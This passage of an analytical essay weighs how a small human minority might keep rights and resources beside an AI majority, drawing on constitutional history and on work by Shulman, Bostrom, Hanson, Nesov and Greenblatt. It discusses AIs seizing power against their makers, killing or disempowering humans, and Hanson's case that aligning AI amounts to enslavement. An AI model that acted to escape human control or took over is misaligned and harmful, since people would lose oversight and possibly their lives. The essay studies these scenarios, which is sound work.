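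The Redstones did not need an army because the court, and the police behind it, did not answer to CBS shareholders. A human bloc would have no court outside the state to turn to. If nearly all the judges and police were AIs, they would have to enforce the rule against the wishes of most other AIs. Investors in Anthropic also know the terms when they buy and can sell if they dislike them, whereas an AI started up under such a constitution would not have agreed to the terms and might be unable to leave.

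### Seats and vetoes

Reserved seats give a minority less power than a veto, but they can last longer. New Zealand has reserved seats in parliament for Māori since 1867, at first far fewer than their share of the population justified. There are now seven. Parliament could abolish them by a simple majority, but it never has.

A few human seats could decide who governs if AIs belonged to rival parties. In a parliament of 120, for example, seven human members would hold the balance if the two AI parties had 58 and 55 seats. Each party would want the humans' support and might defend their seats to keep it. The seven would have little influence if one party held 80 seats. If all the AIs voted together, humans could make speeches but would never affect a result.

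A veto would let humans block a law even when the AIs were united. Cyprus's 1960 constitution gave a similar power to Turkish Cypriots, who were about 18% of the population. Their vice-president could veto decisions on defence and foreign affairs. Tax laws also needed a separate majority of Turkish Cypriot members of parliament, who used this power to block them. In November 1963 the Greek Cypriot president proposed removing the vetoes, and fighting broke out the next month. Turkey, one of three outside guarantors, invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece, and the island is still divided. Humans would have no outside guarantor, and might not want one given what Turkey's intervention did to Cyprus.

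A veto can also only block new decisions. It can't make AI police protect a farm, or make parliament raise a pension that no longer covers the price of food. And the people who hold it may sell it. In the old Polish parliament, a single member could end a session and cancel the laws it had passed, and foreign powers paid members to do so. AIs with 99% of all wealth could easily pay human legislators not to use their veto.

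### Rights that AIs enforce

Constitutions often entrench certain rights by requiring a two-thirds vote to change them. That gives no protection against a group with 99% of the votes, so the constitution would also have to require human consent for any change to those rights. Even then, AI officials could ignore the rights without repealing them.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest building "treaty bots" in advance. These would be AIs designed to uphold a particular agreement, and exact copying could keep them committed to it indefinitely. The same technique could enforce minority rights or a tyranny. The weaker side could design the bot and let the cleverer side inspect it, which would keep the cleverer side from hiding a flaw in it. The weaker side would still need to be able to build a capable enough bot, so humans would have to do this before they fell too far behind.

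Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of contented AIs that want to protect humans and would design later generations to want the same. Humans would then not have to enforce a guarantee against an unwilling majority. But the supportive AIs could lose their majority if other AIs multiplied faster. Suppose that 90% of AIs supported human rights and their numbers grew 18% a year, because they used some of their resources to help humans, while the rest grew 20% a year. The supporters would become a minority after about 131 years. To keep their majority, they would need to limit copying by all AIs.

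### A place of their own

If humans could not share a parliament with AIs on tolerable terms, they might govern their own territory, as the mostly Swedish-speaking people of Finland's Åland Islands do. The islanders number about 30,000, roughly 0.5% of Finland's population. Since the League of Nations settled the islands' status in 1921, they have had their own parliament and been able to restrict who buys land there. Finland's parliament cannot change the law on the islands' autonomy without the consent of the islands' parliament. The islands have no army, and international agreements forbid anyone to station troops there in peacetime.

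Åland is the best evidence here that a very small minority can keep a veto for more than a century. Finland enforces the arrangement against itself because it gives up very little by doing so, its own citizens rely on its courts, and Sweden takes an interest. A human territory might be safe for similar reasons if AIs had little use for its land. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that most future resources are in space, where existing borders don't determine who owns them, and that a society able to use them could soon dwarf one that stayed behind.

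### Zimbabwe and South Africa

White Rhodesians and white South Africans were small minorities that obtained written guarantees as they gave up power. Both had ruled unjustly, taking land by force and keeping nearly all black citizens from voting on equal terms, and the majority had good reason to end their privileges. Their history is used here only as evidence of how long such guarantees last.

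The Lancaster House agreement of December 1979 ended a war between Rhodesia's white government and black nationalist forces. It gave whites, about 3% of the population, 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house of Zimbabwe's parliament, roughly eight times as much representation per person as black citizens. For seven years, parliament could remove those seats only if every member of the lower house agreed. Property had similar protection for ten years. The state could take farmland for resettlement only if its owner was not using it fully, and it had to pay promptly in money that the owner could send abroad. About 6,000 white farmers then held some 40% of the country's land.

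The reserved seats lasted until September 1987, a few months after the seven years ended. The property protection expired in April 1990, and that December parliament amended the constitution so that the state could take any farmland. The new clause promised "fair" compensation but barred the courts from ruling that a payment was unfair. Britain had brokered the settlement and helped to pay for land, but in 1997 it said it had no special responsibility to keep paying.

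Most white farmers nevertheless kept their land through the 1990s. The government was short of money, needed foreign lenders and depended on the farms for exports. In February 2000, voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the state take farms without paying for the land. Many white farmers had openly supported the opposition. Veterans of the independence war and other government supporters then began occupying farms, and in April parliament changed the constitution to give the state much the same power to take land.

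Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled against the seizures of white-owned farms, but the government forced the chief justice into early retirement in 2001, and a court with new judges approved them. When a regional tribunal ruled for the farmers in 2008, the government ignored it, and neighbouring governments later suspended the tribunal. Of about 4,500 white farmers in 2000, only a few hundred were still farming ten years later. The farms' value to the economy did not protect them, and tobacco output fell from 237 million kilograms in 2000 to 48 million in 2008. In 2020 the government agreed to pay $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, but by 2025 it had paid only a small part of this in cash.

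South Africa reserved no seats for whites. For a few years from 1994, any party with at least 5% of the seats could claim places in the cabinet, but the National Party, which had run apartheid, left the government in 1996. The property clause in the 1996 constitution protects every owner and has no end date. The state may take property in the public interest, including for land reform, but must pay a "just and equitable" price that takes account of how the owner acquired it. Changing the clause requires the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.

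That clause has lasted thirty years. The governing African National Congress held more than two-thirds of the seats from 2004 to 2009 and ran all nine provinces, so it could have changed the clause, but it did not. In 2021 it tried to amend the constitution to allow some seizures without payment, but got 204 votes, short of the 267 it needed. A law signed in January 2025 lets the state take land without payment in certain cases, such as when the land is abandoned.

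One likely reason for the difference is that South Africa's clause also protects millions of black homeowners, whereas Zimbabwe's restrictions mostly helped a few thousand white farmers. Zimbabwe's restrictions also had an expiry date, so the majority could wait for them to end. But white South Africans have skills and capital that their government needs, and humans might not have anything that AIs need. India's princes had a constitutional guarantee with no expiry date, but it lasted only 21 years.

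The political scientist Arend Lijphart argues that divided societies should share power through coalition governments that include every main group, a minority veto on vital matters, proportional shares of seats and public jobs, and self-government where possible. In *Patterns of Democracy* (1999) he compared 36 democracies and found that those that spread power widely governed at least as well as those that gave it to a bare majority, and represented women and minorities better. The comparison can't show how much of this came from the institutions, since countries with milder conflicts may find it easier to share power.

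Lijphart also thinks power-sharing works best where no group has a solid majority and where groups are not very unequal in wealth. Neither condition would hold if humans were a tiny minority and AIs acted as one group. The first might hold if AIs were split into factions that were each a minority and wanted protection.

### The AIs' own claim to a vote

Any extra power for humans leaves AIs with less than their numbers would give them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* lists disenfranchisement as one of ten ways a company could wrong Emma, an imagined AI with a human-like mind. Emma lives under laws and social rules, so it has an interest in helping to make them. The company doesn't even let Emma form political opinions, because it doesn't want its product to annoy customers.

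The company might answer that giving Emma power would put humanity at risk. The paper argues that such claims deserve scepticism because people have often excused atrocities as good for their own group. The company also could not escape blame by training Emma to accept its position. Consent is worth little when the people who benefit from it produced it through deception, and Emma could not have agreed beforehand to the training that made it agree.

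Shulman and Bostrom are less troubled by designing AIs to accept human privileges. They point out that a programmer has to give an AI some preferences, and that there may be no natural default. They think a designer could add a mild wish to respect the existing human population without causing inner conflict. Giving a mind this wish from the start is easier to defend than repeatedly changing Emma after it has formed its own views, as its makers do.

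The wrong is also more serious when the privilege is larger. If humans were 0.1% of the population and had 50.1% of the votes, they would be a ruling caste, and AIs could fairly compare them with white Rhodesians, whose refusal to share power led to a war that killed at least 20,000 people. A veto limited to laws that threatened humans' homes, food or safety would leave AIs free to govern nearly everything else. Shulman and Bostrom compare protections for humans to the support that societies give to disabled people, the elderly and the British royal family, which most people accept despite the cost. A narrow privilege gives AIs less reason to revolt but leaves humans with little say over the economy their homes and food depend on.

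### Laws that humans cannot follow

Even a secure veto would be of little use to people who couldn't understand what they were voting on. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes how AIs might change laws faster than people could learn them, write judgments that people couldn't understand, or require precautions against so many risks that no human could comply. In 2023, a city in Brazil passed a law drafted by AI, and some American judges already use AI to research and draft opinions.

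AIs that write laws will also be subject to them, and may write them in their own favor. Kolt gives the example of an AI that relaxes the rules on cryptocurrency because they get in its way. Courts might not catch this, since the AI that drafts a law and the AI that judges it could run on the same model and miss the same problems. Kolt also worries that AI police could detect every minor offence. People who broke an unjust law in protest, or tried to challenge it in court, might be punished before anyone had heard their case.

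Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, may have addressed some of these problems in "Post-AGI Statecraft", a talk that *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists for May 2026. No recording or transcript seems to be available. In an interview with the research group Forethought, he discusses private replacements for government services and how a flood of claims could overwhelm courts and regulators. If AIs filed a million cases with a court that could hear 10,000 a year, a person who filed next would wait a century.

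A partial answer is that most people already can't understand the law. Few have read their country's tax code, and they rely on accountants and lawyers to explain it. AI lawyers could do this far more cheaply, and Kolt suggests using some AIs to check whether other AIs obey the law. But if an accountant is wrong, a tax inspector or a court usually tells the client. If the adviser, the inspector and the judge all ran on the same model, the client might never find out.

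A constitution could also require that any law binding humans be short, public and open to human review for a month before it took effect. For an AI running at a thousand times human speed, that month would feel like 83 years. AIs would probably accept such a delay only for the few laws that applied directly to humans, and they might not include a law that doubled the price of land.

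## How much should humans receive when most minds are not human?

If an AI majority passed a law that doubled the price of land, people would call it unfair. The AIs could answer that an acre supports far more digital minds than humans, and that those minds may get more out of life. Whether the law is unfair depends on how much AIs owe humans. But AIs could be willing to give much more or much less than they owe, and that willingness determines whether complaining helps.

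### Minds that get more from the same resources

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. He used it to object to utilitarianism, which seemed to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers may one day be able to build such beings. They call them "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" sounds insulting.

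"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways that digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Three of them (easy copying, low upkeep costs and faster thinking) would matter on almost any view of welfare. Whether most of the others matter depends on what makes a life go well.

Suppose welfare is pleasure. People enjoy food less as they become full, and boredom limits nearly every other pleasure. Natural selection would also tend to make pain stronger than pleasure, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Someone designing a nonhuman mind could leave out boredom and make its pleasures as intense as the worst human pain.

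If welfare instead means getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. Satisfying that desire would take no resources for billions of years. Many philosophers would not count this as welfare, but a designer could give the mind ordinary desires, such as those for love and knowledge, and satisfy them in virtual reality. Others think a good life must contain things like friendship and virtue, whatever the person wants. A digital mind might have more and deeper friendships than any human, and might never do anything wrong.

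The last route is the size of minds. A given amount of resources would produce the most welfare by running vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare rises more slowly than the resources a mind needs, or a few enormous minds if it rises faster. The best size is unlikely to be the human one.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, written for Arb Research, finds several weak points in Shulman and Bostrom's argument. The ease of copying digital minds shows that there could be many of them, but not that each would use resources efficiently. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might do nothing but repeat it forever, which would be a poor life if a good one needs balance. Pleasure may also have the same maximum intensity in every conscious mind. These objections don't address the arguments from low upkeep costs and speed, though Shulman and Bostrom give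 little evidence that a digital mind would cost less to maintain than a person.

### Not only a problem for utilitarians

Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, no matter who enjoys it. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, digital minds get 120 times as much life as humans from the same energy. If a year of each life is equally good, energy spent on a human produces less than 1% of the welfare it would produce if spent on digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on the simplest version of total utilitarianism, humans should hand over all their resources and let themselves die out once they are no longer useful.

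Most people reject that theory and would say that nobody has to give away all their property, however much good it would do. But many of them also believe that a state should not discriminate in paying benefits, and that people may have as many children as they like. If both beliefs apply to non-human minds, those minds could multiply until they receive most of the benefits.

A state with $80 trillion a year for a basic income could give eight billion humans $10,000 each. If 792 billion digital minds also qualified, an equal payment would fall to $100. If a person needs $6,000 a year to live and a digital mind needs $50, that payment would support a digital mind for two years and a person for six days.

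One reply is that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many states pay disabled people extra because they have greater needs, as the Arb Research critic points out, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the rest. It seems right that humans could claim more on the same grounds, but this doesn't make the payments affordable. Paying everyone what they need would cost about $88 trillion, and the total would grow each time the digital minds copied themselves. The state would have to limit copying, favour humans openly, or do both.

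States already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners who would benefit more from the money, and humans might claim a similar right to look after their own kind. Shulman and Bostrom advise caution, because people have used the same reasoning to justify racial oppression. The reasoning also may not always favour humans over AIs, since somebody who works beside an AI every day may have closer ties to it than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

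One philosopher has tried to defend a human share without favouring humans as such, by arguing that extra welfare counts for less when it goes to a group that already has a great deal. Suppose digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare. If the value of a group's welfare rises with the square root of that welfare, the best division gives humans 0.01% of resources. If it rises with the logarithm instead, humans get half. The theory gives no way to choose between these curves, so it does more to justify a human share than to determine its size.

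### A hundredth of one per cent

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources. The table adds an estimate of how good the first division would be by utilitarian standards if digital minds were 120 times as efficient as humans.

| Humans' share | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | under 1% of the maximum | 100% of the maximum |
| 0% | 100% | none |
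| 0.01% | about 99.99% | perhaps 90% or more |

If the two sides fought over everything with equal chances of winning, each could expect about half of its maximum. With the third division, both get at least 90%. People who are unsure which moral theory is correct have a similar reason to prefer this division, because it does well under both. Shulman and Bostrom would add protection against creating minds that suffer terribly, which would require little sacrifice from humans and which almost every moral view supports.

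The 99.99% is simple proportion. The 90% is a guess, and Shulman and Bostrom base it on the "astronomical wealth" that digital minds would create. Today the world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that would be $1.50 for each person. If the economy grew 20% a year and the human population stayed at eight billion, the same share would be worth:

| Years from now | Yearly income per person |
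|---|---|
| 0 | $1.50 |
| 25 | $140 |
| 50 | $14,000 |
| 75 | $1.3 million |
| 100 | $124 million |

For decades, a fixed share of 0.01% would be too little for humans to survive on, but later it would make them rich. It would be better to start with a high share and lower it as the economy grows. Giving every person $10,000 a year would take two-thirds of economic output today, 0.7% after 25 years, and less than 0.01% after 50. The share would have to stop falling if land or energy became scarce enough to make $10,000 worthless.

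Even with all that growth, 90% may be a little high. Suppose that each tenfold increase in resources improves people's lives by the same amount, counting bare survival as zero. If the total is 10ⁿ times what bare survival takes, then:

value of 0.01% compared with everything = 1 − 4 ÷ *n*

The Sun gives out roughly 10¹⁵ times the power that human bodies use, so 0.01% of it would be about 73% as good as all of it. The starlight of every galaxy that anyone could ever reach is very roughly 10³⁵ times the power that human bodies use, so 0.01% of that would be about 89% as good as all of it. These figures would be higher if there is a limit to how good a human life can get. They would be lower if people found new ways to live well that required a lot of resources, a possibility Bostrom raised in an earlier paper.

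The bargain would be hard to keep, because digital minds would have to honour it long after they could safely ignore it. They would gain only 0.01% by taking the human share. But a committed utilitarian among them would see an enormous amount of welfare in that 0.01%, and might think it wrong to leave that share with humans. A promise would restrain that mind only if it thought promises mattered for their own sake.

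### Hanson's descendants

Robin Hanson doubts that humans should plan to bind digital minds. He argues that parents shape their children when they are young, but each generation then changes the culture as it likes and eventually outvotes and outlives the one before. Few people want to stop this, yet many are horrified by the idea of giving digital minds the same freedom. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says that people who demand perfectly "aligned" AIs mean ones that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled".

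He thinks AIs are literally our descendants. Human behaviour now depends more on culture than on DNA, and developers are filling AIs with human culture, including laughter, friendship, law and love. AIs will pass these on when they build other AIs. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even strange ones, so he thinks fighting AIs is a mistake.

*To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, another of Hanson's essays, describes a future without AI. Over millions of years, people would still change their bodies and minds almost beyond recognition. If they stopped dying of old age, very different generations would live side by side and come into conflict, and the younger ones would usually win. Hardly anyone proposes to halt social change until today's adults can control their great-grandchildren's values, and Hanson asks why AIs should be treated differently.

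Hanson's argument has less bearing on resources than it seems to. A mother can accept that her children will run the world without agreeing to let them sell her house. Hanson himself wants AIs to respect human property, so he would have humans receive roughly whatever they own. But in most societies, children think they owe something even to parents who own nothing and cannot support themselves.

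The comparison with children may also fail. Human children have the same kind of body, basic emotions and needs as their parents, even as cultures have changed. One of Hanson's readers imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter, who would find most of it baffling but would recognise families, love and beauty. The reader thought the same hunter would see nothing worth caring about in a world of spotless, empty houses kept by machines whose only goal was cleaning. Hanson claims that developers will train AIs to fit into a human economy, and Carlsmith thinks he too quickly concludes from this that AIs will have values like ours.

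People who inherit a culture can still be cruel to the people it came from. The Romans eagerly adopted Greek art, philosophy and gods, but in 146 BC they destroyed Corinth, killed most of the men they found there and sold the women and children as slaves. Another reader told Hanson that he would be only a little sad if a better species peacefully replaced humans, but he feared that it would slaughter or starve them.

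On slavery, Carlsmith distinguishes choosing which mind to create from controlling one that already exists. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips, and someone pushes it towards another button that creates Bill, who has ordinary morals. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Hanson's charge is much stronger against a company that keeps retraining an existing AI, as Emma's makers do.

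Hanson also says we should be glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith replies that any being is likely to be glad of whatever produced it, even one that wanted to cause as much suffering as possible. He would ask whether the Greeks, after thinking it over, would be glad of how values have changed since. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind if someone had explained what was wrong with it, in which case he lost nothing he would have wanted to keep. But Hanson thinks values drift mostly for reasons that have little to do with argument. If so, the Greeks might have been horrified, and their example gives us no reason to welcome the same happening to us. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to press the point.

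### Who has a claim?

An AI that feels nothing may have no welfare or freedom. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a median 70% chance that machine-learning systems could in principle have experiences, and a median 88% chance that brain simulations could. They gave a 20% chance that nobody will ever create a digital mind.

There is still a utilitarian case for giving AIs nearly everything even if they probably feel nothing. If an AI has only a 10% chance of feeling anything, but would get 120 times as much welfare as a human from the same energy, its expected welfare is still 12 times the human's. A cautious person would still hesitate, because if humans gave up everything and the AIs turned out to feel nothing, no welfare would be left.

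Living people also have claims that merely possible minds lack. Letting a person starve wrongs her, but no one is deprived if a digital mind is never created. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this kind of view in 1973, writing that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have good reason not to create beings with stronger claims than their own, since they would then owe those beings a great deal.

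In its strictest form, this view implies that almost nobody alive in 200 years could complain that we had made her worse off, however hot we left the planet, because climate policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. Shulman and Bostrom reject the strict form for this reason, but would allow some extra weight for people who already exist. The Arb Research critic notes that one can think there is no duty to create happy people without accepting this conclusion about climate policy.

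The view gives humans a strong reason to go slowly in creating digital minds, but it helps humans much less after those minds exist. Once there are a trillion digital minds, they are no longer merely possible, so starving them would wrong them too.

### Is kindness to humans cheap enough to expect?

Vladimir Nesov thinks humans may do reasonably well regardless of what they deserve, because looking after them would take so few resources that AIs would need only a slight wish for them to do well. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he predicts that humans will probably lose control for good but live as well as a small amount of matter and energy allows.

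Nesov expects humans to benefit from having nothing a superintelligent AI would want. Farm animals and conquered peoples have suffered because others wanted something from them, but the AI would have no reason to force humans to work or to cage them. He thinks it might feel about humans as we would about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want to wipe out such a civilisation if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. AIs could learn that much goodwill from human writing, or from training that only partly succeeded.

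Duvenaud and others argue that people have lived well because rulers needed them, while Nesov argues almost the reverse. Both can be partly right, because rulers who no longer need people lose a motive for exploiting them and a motive for keeping them alive.

Nesov does not think a sliver of the reachable universe would be a good bargain for humanity. By his count, colonists from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies. With only a sliver of them, people who might have grown into minds as great as any AI would run out of matter before they could. He guesses that humans have a 2% chance of getting a significant share of the galaxies and a 20% chance of extinction.

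Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument about resources in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He says that if AIs seized power against their makers' wishes, keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month. He estimates that this would reduce the resources they eventually have by well under a billionth. The 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is more than 100,000 times as large a share.

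Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, thinks an AI would not spare humans merely because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. About 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light falls on Earth. An AI that built solar collectors all around the Sun would have to give up that fraction of the light to leave a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault can afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

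Nesov agrees that some goodwill is essential, so Nesov and Greenblatt mainly disagree about whether AIs would have any. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, while one of his readers put it at no more than 10–15%. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has observed a superintelligent AI.

### Cheap problems that nobody fixes

A slight wish to help others is often not enough to make people act, either. Nearly everyone would prefer that people not die of malaria, but the disease killed almost 600,000 people in 2023. The world spent about $4 billion on fighting it that year, roughly half of what the World Health Organization said was needed. The shortfall was about 0.004% of the world's income.

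A billionth of the world's income is about $120,000 a year, and people spend more than that on the kākāpō, a flightless parrot in New Zealand. Rangers move the birds to islands without predators, feed them and fit them with radio transmitters. But people had brought cats, rats and stoats to New Zealand long before anyone thought of saving the kākāpō, and by 1995 only 51 were known to survive. Help can save a species and still come too late for most of its members.

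Nesov replies that rich people face thousands of problems that are cheap to solve and cannot solve them all, whereas the species that created AI would stand out. Greenblatt also thinks AIs might be better than human organisations at attending to tiny priorities, which he admits humans are very bad at.

Another difficulty is that a tiny fraction of the universe is still enormous. Nesov thinks every few years of delay would put one more galaxy forever out of reach, because the universe is expanding. If it takes three years to lose one, a month's delay loses a thirty-sixth of a galaxy, or nearly three billion stars in one the size of ours. This is about seven parts in a trillion of four billion galaxies. An AI willing to give humans a small proportion of what it has will hardly notice the loss, but one that weighs humans against three billion stars may decide that humans are not worth more,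 even though it too could truthfully be said to care slightly. Greenblatt expects the first kind of caring and thinks it natural, since few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

Even AIs of the first kind might let people die if they were impatient or at war with one another. A month's delay would matter little to a civilisation with trillions of years ahead of it, but it could decide a war. Greenblatt thinks AIs might also kill many people in the course of taking over. Although he thinks AIs would probably care a little about humans, he estimates that if such a takeover happened, about half of all people would die, and that there would be a 25% chance of extinction.

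People who survive because of AIs' goodwill might not like how they are kept alive. Greenblatt says AIs could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which could take only a trillionth of all resources. Some people would welcome being run as software, while others would regard it as death. If humans have a fair claim to 0.01% of all resources, AIs could keep every human alive in comfort and still withhold nearly everything they owed.
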